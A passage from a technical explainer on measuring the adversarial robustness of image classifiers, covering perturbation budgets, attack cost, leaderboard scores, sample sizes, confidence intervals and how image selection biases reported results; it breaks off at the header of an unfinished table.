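The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is about 76 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Many earlier ImageNet papers allowed 16 steps (16/255), and the standard is now 4 (4/255). Croce and colleagues explain that researchers choose these limits so that no permitted change alters an image's correct label. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 after its black background turns dark grey. A photograph can be changed less before its correct label is in doubt, especially if that label depends on fine detail such as the texture of a dog's coat.

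A small budget is also enough to tell a defended network from an ordinary one. When Pestana and colleagues ran PGD on three ordinary networks at ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, accuracy fell from 70–77% to at most 1% on each of five random test sets. Even at ε = 0.002, or half a brightness step, ordinary PGD succeeded on about two-thirds of images.

A larger budget makes the test harder, and a defence that does well at 4/255 may fail completely at 16/255. Robust accuracy can never rise as the budget grows, because every change allowed at the smaller budget is still allowed at the larger one. This gives readers a simple check on a results table. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, Pestana and colleagues measured these accuracies on one of their test sets, in per cent:

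| Attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.4 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Giving FGSM four times the budget made it less effective, and the model's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 9.6%. By ε = 0.04, its single step was overshooting adversarial examples closer to the original image. The PGD row shows that such examples existed for every image. Even without that row, the rise in accuracy would have been enough to show that FGSM was too weak.

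### Resizing and cropping

ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, but most networks need a fixed size. The usual method scales a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then cuts out the central 224 × 224 pixels. For a photograph of 500 × 375 pixels, this keeps about 57% of the picture. Some models use other input sizes, such as 300 × 300.

In the standard test, the attacker alters the image after these steps. The attacker controls 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image and 270,000 in a 300 × 300 image. The larger image gives the attacker more values to change but also gives the model more detail, so it is hard to predict whether the attacker or the model gains. Croce and colleagues concede that the attacker's search space is not fully comparable between models. They allow any input size and treat it as a design choice, like the choice of network.

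They also use 4/255 for every input size. This is reasonable under the L-infinity norm, which limits each value separately. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation of L2 size 6.1 at 224 × 224 and 8.2 at 300 × 300, so an attacker with a fixed L2 limit who spread the changes evenly would have to change each pixel of the larger image less.

In the standard test, the attacker also controls the network's exact input, since they change the image after cropping. Someone who could only upload a photograph would be a weaker attacker, because their changes would have to survive resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels. The standard test is therefore more cautious than one that only allows uploads.

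Croce and colleagues found that using different versions of two common software packages changed the same model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of 5,000 images. They suspect that the versions resize images slightly differently. They therefore specify exact versions for their benchmark, although they do not expect the differences to affect the ranking of defences.

### What a full test costs

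Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network. On one V100 graphics card, the attack took 1.6 hours on 5,000 ImageNet images. At that rate, all 50,000 validation images would take about 16 hours.

This test took little compute because the network was not very accurate. It misclassified 47% of the images before any attack, so AutoAttack could skip them. Only 25% were still classified correctly after all four attacks. AutoAttack stops testing an image once an attack succeeds, so it runs the whole sequence on every image that survives but does less work on those that fail early.

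A more robust network therefore takes longer to test. Croce and colleagues also timed a much wider network that kept 63% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Testing it on 10,000 images took 11.8 hours, or 4.2 seconds per image. That is nearly four times as long as on ImageNet, although a CIFAR-10 image has only 1/49 as many values.

If one pass through a leading ImageNet model takes ten times as long as one through the ResNet-18, and 60% of images survive instead of 25%, the test would take roughly 24 times as long, assuming the surviving images take up most of the computing time. That is about 38 hours for 5,000 images, or 16 days for all 50,000. Newer graphics cards are several times faster than a V100, and several cards can share the work, but few researchers would use this much computing time on every version of a defence they try.

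Most papers also need more than one test. Pestana and colleagues attacked three networks with three attacks at three strengths each, so each set of images needed 27 runs. On the full validation set, they would have had to attack 1.35 million images. They used sets of 5,000 instead, the same number that RobustBench uses. A smaller test set is a sensible way to reduce the computation, but the score then depends on which images it contains.

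### JumpReLU, from digits to photographs

Many researchers avoid the cost altogether by testing only on small images. The question is then whether their results carry over to ImageNet, and JumpReLU is a case that one later paper cites as a failure. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, proposed it as a cheap defence for networks that are already trained. An ordinary ReLU passes on any positive signal. A JumpReLU passes a signal on only if it exceeds a threshold κ:

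J(z) = z if z > κ, and 0 otherwise.

The idea is that small perturbations produce small signals inside the network, which the threshold blocks. A higher κ blocks more of them but also removes information the network needs, so Erichson and colleagues chose a different value for each network. The table gives their results for ordinary networks under a white-box PGD attack, with accuracy in per cent before and after the change.

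| Network and dataset | κ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 1.0 | 99.55 → 99.53 | 66.69 → 83.21 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 89.46 → 87.52 | 6.38 → 18.56 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 92.07 → 91.10 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 94.31 → 92.58 | 0.37 → 0.95 |

Without adversarial training, JumpReLU added 17 points on MNIST, 12 points for a small network on CIFAR-10 and less than one point for the two modern networks, MobileNetV2 and a WideResNet, which also had much lower thresholds. After adversarial training, it helped the modern networks more, adding about 6 points for MobileNetV2 and 7 for the WideResNet, but added only 3 points for the small network on MNIST and 5 for the one on CIFAR-10.

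Even these gains are uncertain. Erichson and colleagues found that PGD needs more steps to do the same damage to a network with JumpReLU, but they ran only seven steps on CIFAR-10, which favours the defence. Their MNIST attack was also weaker than usual. An ordinary network should fall to about 0% accuracy at ε = 0.3, but theirs kept 66.69%. They gave ε as 0.01, which is the size of one step in their formula, and named no separate limit on the total change. The 94.36% they report for an adversarially trained MNIST network with JumpReLU is therefore not comparable with the 93.20% they quote for the Mądry network.

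Erichson and colleagues also measured the smallest change that fools each network, and the result depended heavily on the attack. With DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundary between two classes as flat, JumpReLU raised the average change needed for the WideResNet about tenfold, from 1.4% to 14.3% of the size of the image. With the trust-region method, a stronger attack, the average rose only from 1.3% to 1.9%. Most of the tenfold gain probably arose because DeepFool missed smaller changes that would have fooled the altered network.

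In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) write that JumpReLU works well on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but "is not effective on ImageNet", citing the original JumpReLU paper. Neither that paper nor the version that Erichson and colleagues published in 2020, which covers the same two datasets, tests JumpReLU on ImageNet. The citation therefore does not support the claim.

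The claim may still be true. JumpReLU barely helped the two ordinary networks in the table that most resemble ImageNet models, so there is little reason to expect it to help more on ImageNet. But that is a prediction from CIFAR-10 results, and someone comparing defences should not record it as a measured failure.

### The best scores and their cost in clean accuracy

The highest ImageNet score on RobustBench in mid-2026 was 59.68%, at the standard budget of 4/255. The table gives some of the entries Croce and colleagues list, in per cent. The last column shows how far each model's clean accuracy falls below 91.0%, the best result for any ordinary model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose.

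| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 | 12.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 | 12.1 |
| MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80 | 58.92 | 12.2 |
| MixedNUTS | 81.48 | 58.50 | 9.5 |
| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 64.02 | 34.96 | 27.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52 | 0.00 | 14.5 |

Swin-L is a large transformer network for images. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, which helps explain its higher clean accuracy. The first two models differ by only 0.12 percentage points, or six images out of 5,000, so their order means little.

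Robust accuracy has improved a great deal since 2020, when the best entry scored 38.14%. But progress on the leaderboard has stalled, and Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024. The leading model still misclassifies about two in five images when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to four brightness steps. That figure includes images it misclassifies without an attack.

The last column overstates how much the defence reduces clean accuracy, because the 91.0% belongs to CoCa, a model whose design and training differ from those of the robust models in many ways. The two ResNet-50 entries are a fairer comparison because the network is the same. There, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points and raised robust accuracy from zero to 35%.

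Bunzel made the same kind of comparison for every ImageNet model on the leaderboard and found an average loss of 8.5 points against ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The study counts 30 robust models, but its averages match RobustBench's list only if the ordinary ResNet-50 is one of the 30. Without it, the average loss is about 8.8 points. The clean accuracy of the ten most robust models is closer to that of a typical ordinary model, at about 4.6 points below the median.

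The choice of network can matter as much as the defence. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, adversarially trained many kinds of network and tested them on RobustBench's 5,000 images. A ResNet-50 kept 34.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as Salman and colleagues' result. Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L, kept 47.42%. Part of that difference may come from the training, because their standard recipe for transformers is longer and alters the training images more heavily. Either way, a new defence tested on Swin-B could beat an older one tested on a ResNet-50 by 12 points without improving on ordinary adversarial training.

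The ranking at the top also depends on the attack. Bunzel puts MeanSparse first with 62.12%, its score under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists it at 58.92%. RobustBench uses the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, so another attack presumably found adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. The case resembles that of JumpReLU, because MeanSparse also alters a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse is 2.6 points more robust than the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues, which lacks this step, but by RobustBench's figure it is 0.6 points less robust.

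## Choosing how many images to test

When an evaluator attacks only some of the available images, the robust accuracy they report is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Another draw of images would have given a slightly different score. If n images are a random sample and the true share that survives the attack is p, the standard error, which is the score's typical distance from p, is

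standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p. The evaluator does not know p, but can use the measured score instead when calculating the standard error. The margin is widest at a score of 50%, and the best ImageNet defences score not far above that.

| Images tested | 95% margin at a score of 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 |
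| 500 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images, and so roughly four times the computing time. For the same number of images, the margin is 40% smaller at a score of 10% or 90% than at 50%.

An evaluator who attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images knows the score on those images without sampling error. The test set is itself a sample, so the margin of ±1.0 still applies to other images of the same kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where only the fixed set matters. Robustness is different because an attacker has no reason to use only images from the test set.

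In the formula, n is the number of images, not the number of attacks, so attacking each of 100 images towards ten target labels still gives n = 100. The formula also assumes that the images are drawn at random, so it does not apply to the first 1,000 digits of MNIST, which were all written by students.

### Scores close to 0% or 100%

If no image survives, the formula gives a standard error of zero, however few images the evaluator tested. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies to measure how often the formula's 95% intervals contain the true value in small samples. With 100 questions per test, the intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The paper is about language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any test with right and wrong answers.

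They recommend the Wilson interval, among others. With p̂ for the measured score and z = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Suppose one image out of 100 survives. The simple formula gives a 95% interval from about −1% to 3%, which includes impossible values, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. In simulations reported in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), 95% Wilson intervals contained the true value between 92.5% and 97.5% of the time in most cases, while the simple intervals consistently contained it less than 95% of the time. With a thousand images and a score near 50%, the two methods give almost the same interval.

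If an attack succeeds on none of n images, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the true rate is r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. The true rate could therefore be as high as 3% after a hundred failed attacks, or 0.3% after a thousand. The same rule limits the share of images that could survive the attack when none in the sample did. The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper end, 3.7% for 100 images, because it allows for error in both directions.

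### Repeating the attack on the same images

Many papers print a ± after each score, which is often the spread over several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in an attack or training run. This spread can be far smaller than the sampling error.

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on a ResNet-18 with RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images. The average robust accuracy was 25.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.010 points between runs. Each image accounts for 0.02 points, so the number of images still classified correctly under attack hardly changed. The standard error from sampling 5,000 images is 0.61 points, about sixty times the standard deviation between runs. For one CIFAR-10 model under the L2 norm, the four runs averaged 78.80% with a standard deviation of 0.000, although the standard error from sampling was 0.4 points.

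Wang separates the two kinds of variation for language models, and the same split works for attacks. Let qᵢ be the chance that image i survives one run of the attack. If an evaluator runs the attack K times on each of n images and averages the results, then

variance of the score = [variance of q between images + (average of q(1 − q))/K] / n.

Extra images shrink both terms, but extra runs shrink only the second. That term is already tiny when AutoAttack is run on a deterministic model, because nearly every q is close to 0 or 1. Wang adds that rerunning a test on a fixed set of questions cannot reveal the first term, however many times it is repeated.

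Evaluations should report variation between training seeds separately, because the same recipe can produce quite different networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies a fast form of adversarial training that sometimes loses its robustness abruptly during training. This happened in half the runs without a safeguard. Four runs with the safeguard all kept their robustness and scored 50.45% ± 0.20 under AutoAttack on the full CIFAR-10 test set, 0.46 points above the strongest published fast method. The ±0.20 measures variation between the trained networks and does not include the standard error from the choice of images, which is 0.50 points.

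Pooling the runs does not help either. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, used each of several methods to train six networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, without adversarial training. For one method, the networks classified none of 5,000 images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 in any of the six runs. Treating these results as 30,000 separate tests would put the upper limit on robust accuracy at 0.01%, but the safer limit is 0.06% because there were only 5,000 different images. Alqithami also notes that repeated predictions on the same images are not independent observations.

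Rerunning an attack helps when the evaluator keeps the worst result for each image, as with PGD's random restarts. This reduces the chance that the attack misses an adversarial example that exists. Testing more images doesn't correct this error, and confidence intervals don't account for it.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give an example of this error. They attacked an ordinary ImageNet transformer under a limit on the total change to the image, then repeated the attack with an added rule that no single value could change by more than 4/255. Removing that rule, like increasing the budget, should let the attacker do at least as well. But the attack succeeded on 63.50% of images without the rule and 67.25% with it, so the attack without the rule missed adversarial examples for at least 3.75% of the images.

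Sampling error can push a score in either direction, but a weak attack always makes the defence look stronger than it is. The lighter attack on the Mądry network inflated its score by almost four points. Running the strongest attack on 1,000 random digits would have given a margin of error of only ±1.9 points. This would have taken five times as much computation as running the lighter attack on all 10,000, but the result would probably have been more accurate. An evaluator with little computing time should first use a small sample to find an attack that is strong enough, then use the remaining time to test more images.

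### Comparing two defences on the same images

Suppose two researchers each test a defence on their own random sample of 1,000 images, and both scores are near 50%. The standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.2 points. The scores would have to differ by about 4.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Testing both defences on the same images usually makes the comparison more precise, because an image that is easy to attack under one defence tends to be easy to attack under the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since it takes no extra data. The evaluator only has to keep the result for each image.

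Suppose both defences survive on 450 of 1,000 images and both fail on another 450. Defence A alone survives on 60, and defence B alone on 40. Their scores are 51% and 49%. McNemar's test ignores the 900 images on which the defences agree. If they were equally robust, each of the other 100 images would be like a coin toss between them. The test statistic is

z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0,

which is just above the usual threshold of 1.96. The gap of 2 points has a standard error of 1.0, less than half of what two separate samples would give.

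This result is borderline, and whether it is significant depends on which version of McNemar's test is used. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses the test to compare detectors of AI-written text, applies a correction when counts are large and an exact calculation when fewer than 25 cases differ. Here, the correction subtracts 1 from the difference of 20, which lowers z to 1.9. A researcher with such a result should test more images before claiming a lead.

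The scores alone are not enough to run the test. The same 2-point gap can be convincing or meaningless, depending on how often the defences disagree:

| A alone survives | B alone survives | Images on which they differ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 260 | 240 | 500 | 0.9 |

Two defences with unrelated weaknesses would give results like those in the last row, and testing them on the same images would gain nothing. Most pairs should fall somewhere in between. Across many pairs of language models, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference was usually about as large as that of a single model's score. If the same held here, a gap of about 3.1 points would be significant at 1,000 images and 50% accuracy. Defences built on the same network may well agree more often than those language models did.

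Without the results for each image, a reader can still work out how few images the defences must differ on for a lead to pass the uncorrected test. For a lead of g images, the limit is about (g/1.96)². The fast training method's lead of 0.46 points is 46 images out of 10,000. In a comparison of one network from each method, that lead would pass if the two networks differed on at most 550 images, or 5.5% of the test set. Two networks trained by different methods could differ that little, but it is far from certain.

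*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* has stronger evidence. It replaces the last step of existing robust networks with a distance-based classifier and reports ImageNet gains of 1.5 to 2.7 points on 5,000 images. The smallest gain, about 75 images, would be statistically significant unless the old and new versions differed on more than 1,460 images, over a quarter of the set. That much disagreement is unlikely because the rest of each network stayed fixed. The gains are probably not an accident of sampling, though a stronger attack could still shrink them.

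In the same paper, a version of the network with one component removed scored 0.1 points above the original, a lead of about five images. A lead of five can never pass the exact test. Even if the two defences differed on only five images, and all five favoured the same defence, two equally good defences would produce that result one time in 16. The top ImageNet entry on RobustBench leads the second by six images, which would pass only if the second model never survived on an image where the first failed.

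The same reasoning helps to plan a test. If two defences disagree on a share d of the images and the evaluator wants to detect a gap g, the sample needs at least

n = d × (1.96/g)².

With 10% disagreement and a gap of 2 points, n is about 960. This is a minimum, because with that many images, chance would push the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. The evaluator needs roughly twice as many for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With the same disagreement, the minimum for a gap of half a point is more than 15,000 images, which is more than the CIFAR-10 test set contains.

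### Sample sizes in recent papers

Many papers test only a small part of ImageNet's validation set to save computing time. *STROKE* (2026), which presents a black-box attack that draws strokes over a picture, used 500 images. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) used 1,000 that the model had labelled correctly. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether compressing an image removes adversarial changes, limited its ImageNet experiments to 1,000 random images to save computation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), whose defence is meant to clean images before classification, used 512 from each dataset for the same reason.

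| Paper | What it tests | Test data | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STROKE* | Attack | ImageNet | 500 |
| *AMRM-Pure* | Defence | ImageNet and three smaller datasets | 512 from each |
| Räber and colleagues | Defence | ImageNet | 1,000 |
| *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* | Attack | ImageNet | 1,000 |
| *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* | Privacy defences | Faces | 1,024 |
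| *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* | Defence | ImageNet | 5,000 |
| Alqithami | Training method | ImageNet-100 | 5,000 |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* | Defence | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 |

The n in the formula is the number of images used to calculate the success rate, which can be smaller than the number drawn. Shirian and colleagues, like many who study attacks, calculate success rates only over images that the model labels correctly before the attack. If a defended network has 75% clean accuracy, a sample of 1,000 leaves about 750 images to attack, and the margin of error at a 50% success rate grows from ±3.1 to ±3.6 points.

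When these papers report uncertainty, it often concerns something other than the choice of images. Alqithami gives 95% intervals for differences in clean accuracy, but calculates them from the variation between training runs. *AMRM-Pure* averages its results over five seeds. At a score of 50%, the average would have a margin of about ±1.9 points if each seed drew a fresh set of 512 images, for up to 2,560 in total, but ±4.3 if all five used the same set. The results tables in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* give no intervals.

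*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that ranking results without standard errors or confidence intervals treats every difference as meaningful. Readers can calculate the standard error of a single score themselves from the score and the number of images. They can do so for a paired comparison only if the evaluators also publish which images survived the attack under each defence.

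### When a small sample is enough

A few dozen images have often been enough to discredit a defence when it collapses under attack. Suppose its designers report 50% robust accuracy, and a new attack within the same budget breaks the first 20 images of a random sample. If the claim were right, the chance of that happening would be about one in a million. If the attack breaks all of the first 100, robust accuracy is at most about 3%, and it hardly matters whether the exact figure is 0% or 2%. Alqithami extended one test from 1,000 images to 5,000, and robust accuracy stayed at zero.

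Räber and colleagues found a similarly clear effect on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. They protected a ResNet-50 with a learned compression method called ELIC and attacked it with a repeated version of FGSM at ε = 8/255. The network's accuracy was 98% when the attack did not account for the compression and 28% when it did. Fifty images would have been plenty to detect a drop of 70 points.

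In the same experiment, accuracy was 21% with ordinary JPEG compression and 20% with HiFiC, another learned method. Imagenette has 3,925 validation images, and results from two separate samples of that size would need to differ by about 1.8 points to show that one method is better. The test is therefore large enough to show that neither method protects the network well, but the scores alone cannot establish which is better.

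An evaluator can start by attacking 100 random images. If the attack succeeds on almost all of them, there is little reason to test more. If the defence still classifies many of them correctly, the evaluator should continue to a sample size chosen beforehand, because stopping whenever the score looks good would make the defence appear more robust than it is.

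## Choosing which images to test

Confidence intervals account for chance in random sampling. They do not correct for a selection rule that favours some kinds of image, and a larger sample chosen by the same rule has the same bias. On ImageNet, evaluators mostly choose images at random, take one from each class, keep only those the tested model classifies correctly, or keep only those on which several models agree. Some combine two of these rules.

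Choosing images at random gives each one the same chance of selection, so the choice doesn't bias the score. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares four adversarially trained networks on the same random sample of 1,000 validation images, so an unusually easy sample would tend to raise all four scores together.

Choosing one image at random from each class is also unbiased, because ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of every class. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) uses 20,480 images that cover every class, but not equally. The selection becomes biased when the evaluator looks at the model's answers before choosing. *BTP report* (Kalaria, 2022), a student project on cleaning attacked images, used 1,000 photographs, each from a different class, all of which the tested network classified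 correctly.

Testing one correctly labelled image from each class gives hard classes as much weight as easy ones. Suppose a network correctly labels 45 of the 50 photographs in an easy class and 10 of the 50 in a hard class, and an attack leaves 36 of the 45 and 2 of the 10 correctly labelled. Robust accuracy on all 55 images is 69%. If one of the correctly labelled images is drawn at random from each class, the expected score is the average of 80% and 20%, which is 50%.

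An evaluation also needs to define what counts as a correct answer. Kalaria counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's ten highest-rated labels, which helps to explain why an undefended ResNet-18 kept 36.1% accuracy under an iterative attack at ε = 10/255.

### Keeping only the images a model gets right

Suppose a defended classifier labels 760 of 1,000 random photographs correctly, and 380 of them survive an attack. Its clean accuracy is 76% and its robust accuracy is 38%. An evaluator who attacks only the 760 would report 50% for the same classifier under the same attack. The two figures are related by

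robust accuracy on all images = clean accuracy × robust accuracy on correctly classified images,

which gives 0.76 × 0.50 = 0.38. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly, so readers have to check before comparing scores. The ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues, with 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy on RobustBench, would score 54.6% after filtering. That looks close to the leading model's unfiltered 59.68%.

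The conversion works in both directions if the paper gives the clean accuracy on the same sample and the defended model itself did the filtering. It also assumes that an image misclassified before the attack counts as an error even if the attack corrects it, as some attacks do. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that a network trained and tested on FGSM examples can be much more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The paper calls this label leaking, because FGSM computes the perturbation from the correct label and the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. An evaluator who counted these corrected images as successes could report a robust accuracy above the clean accuracy, which the definition of robust accuracy rules out.

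The argument for testing only correctly classified images is that evaluators learn nothing from attacking an image the model already misclassifies. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), which proposes a defence that moves pixels around, started with 1,000 random ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 that classified 76% of them correctly. It attacked only the correctly classified images, because an attacker can succeed on the rest by submitting the original image unchanged.

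Filtering out misclassified images matters most when a paper reports the average change an attacker needs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, an attacker who can choose the easiest wrong label needs no change in 20% of cases. If the other images needed an average change of 2.0, including these zeros would lower the average to 1.6, even though the attack was the same.

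However, a filtered score hides any loss of clean accuracy. A program that always answers "goldfish" is right on 50 of the 50,000 validation images, and no attack can change its answer, so its robust accuracy on correctly classified images is 100%. Filtering can also reverse the ranking of more realistic defences. A defence with 60% clean and 36% robust accuracy scores 60% after filtering, while the classifier with 76% clean and 38% robust accuracy scores only 50%, even though it classifies more images correctly under attack. A filtered score is therefore useful only when reported with the clean accuracy.

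### Keeping only the images several models get right

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, tested a defence that randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros. They randomly chose 5,000 validation images that all four of their undefended networks classified correctly, so clean accuracy without the defence was 100%. With the defence, it was between 97.3% and 99.3%.

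Those figures do not reliably show how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. Four networks all classified these images correctly, so the defence could only lose correct answers, whereas on the full set it might also have corrected some errors. The measured loss may therefore be too high. But such images are also easier than average, which makes it too low. The figures do not show which effect is larger.

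Xie and colleagues explained that attacking misclassified images is less meaningful. That reason justifies removing the images that the tested network gets wrong, but not those that it gets right and another network gets wrong. The latter are probably harder than average to classify and easier to attack.

The filter makes more sense for transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes an adversarial example on one network and tries it on another. Both networks need to classify the original correctly, and using only images that every network classifies correctly lets the evaluator test every pair on the same set. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested such an attack on 5,000 images that all seven of its networks classified correctly.

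If an evaluator keeps only the images that a different network labels correctly, readers cannot calculate the defended network's exact robust accuracy on the full sample from the filtered score. Suppose an ordinary network labels 760 of 1,000 images correctly, and the evaluator attacks a defended network on only those 760. If the defended network still labels 370 correctly, the filtered score is 48.7%. It could label any number of the other 240 correctly under attack, so its robust accuracy on the full sample lies between 37% and 61%.

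The defended network's clean accuracy narrows the range. If the network labels 730 of the 1,000 images correctly, including 700 of the 760 that the filter kept, it labels only 30 of the removed images correctly. At most those 30 can be added to the images that survive the attack, so the range shrinks to between 37% and 40%. An evaluator who filters this way should therefore report how many images the filter kept and the defended network's clean accuracy inside and outside the filtered set.

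The choice of images doesn't matter when a defence fails completely. Under the strongest attack that Xie and colleagues tried, their Inception-v3 network kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had classified correctly before the attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0.0% at ε = 0.031 with an attack that averaged over the defence's random resizing and padding.

Even images that many networks classify correctly vary greatly in how easily they can be turned into successful adversarial examples. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found 19,025 ImageNet validation images, 38% of the total, that seven networks all classified correctly. They sorted these by how close the second-highest predicted probability came to the highest. PGD examples made on a large vision transformer fooled AlexNet, an older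 network, for 1.7% of the images in the tenth with the clearest predictions and 88.2% of those in the tenth with the least clear predictions.

Ozbulak and colleagues also drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images from the full 19,025. The success rate for the same pair of networks ranged from 28.1% to 40.4%, with an average of 34.2%. They conclude that even random sampling can lead to conflicting results. The most extreme samples do conflict, but sampling error alone would produce a range of about 11 points over so many draws, and 95% of the samples should fall within about 3 points of the average.

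They suggest dropping the easiest and hardest images. This reduced the largest gap between samples, over all pairs of networks, from 12.5 to 7.6 points. But it changes what the test measures, because a defence has to handle those images too. A larger random sample would reduce the variation while still including them.

### Easy and hard subsets of the validation images

In February 2020, Pestana and colleagues tested undefended networks on their five random subsets of 5,000 ImageNet validation images and on two other subsets. They called one "Best", on which the networks were unusually accurate, and the other "Worst". The table shows results for ResNet-50 in per cent, with the attacks at ε = 0.01. The fourth column shows the FGSM score divided by clean accuracy.

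| Subset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | FGSM score on correctly classified images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random subsets | 74.8–77.0 | 6.7–8.0 | 9.0–10.5 | 0.0–0.1 |
| Best | 96.9 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 0.1 |
| Worst | 73.7 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 0.0 |

The random subsets differ by little more than a percentage point under FGSM, but the score on Best is nearly four times the score on Worst. Higher clean accuracy explains only a small part of that gap. If FGSM had failed on about 10% of the correctly classified images in Best, as it did in the random subsets, the score would have been between 9% and 10%.

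PGD reduced the network's accuracy to almost zero on every subset, so when FGSM failed on an image, it was almost always because the attack was too weak. How often FGSM fails depends heavily on the images. An author who compared an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on Best with someone else's result on a random subset could report a gain of about 11 points without adding any defence.

A strong attack removed the effect here because true robust accuracy was close to zero on all the subsets. It might not do so for a defence that really protects half the images. Some photographs may be further than others from any wrong label, and a subset with many of them would then raise the score even under a perfect attack.

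Pestana and colleagues recognised that results on Best would be misleading, and tested their defence, ResUpNet, on one of the random subsets and on Worst. They also published the indices of the images in every subset, so other researchers can use the same images.

### Photographs chosen because they survive an attack

In November 2020, Pestana and colleagues built a dataset of images that are hard to attack. They used keywords to download about a million recent photographs from Flickr, roughly 1,000 for each ImageNet class. DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all gave the expected label for 434,337 of them. The researchers then attacked these with PGD at ε = 0.01 and kept the 15,554 (3.6%) that all three networks still classified correctly.

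The selected photographs are far from representative of ImageNet. They include none from 396 of the 1,000 classes, and half of the remaining classes have seven or fewer. A simple classifier using only texture measurements could tell the selected images from others 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Images with less contrast between neighbouring pixels were more likely to be selected.

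This dataset, ImageNet-R, is easily confused with a better-known one of the same name, which contains 30,000 paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of objects from 200 classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses the better-known one.

Pestana and colleagues measured how much the choice of images helps a defence using BaRT, which applies randomly chosen transformations, such as blurring and JPEG compression, in random order before classification. With this defence, ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 was 5.9% on ordinary Flickr images and 93.9% on the selected ones.

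That comparison is circular. ResNet-50 helped to select the images, which were chosen because they survived PGD at ε = 0.01, the same attack and budget as in the test. Without any defence, ResNet-50 already scored 99.8% on these images, so BaRT lowered its score. Networks that took no part in the selection give a fairer test. The table shows their percentage accuracy under the same attack.

| Network | Helped select the images | Ordinary images, no defence | Ordinary images, BaRT | Selected images, no defence | Selected images, BaRT |
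|---|---|---|---|---|---|
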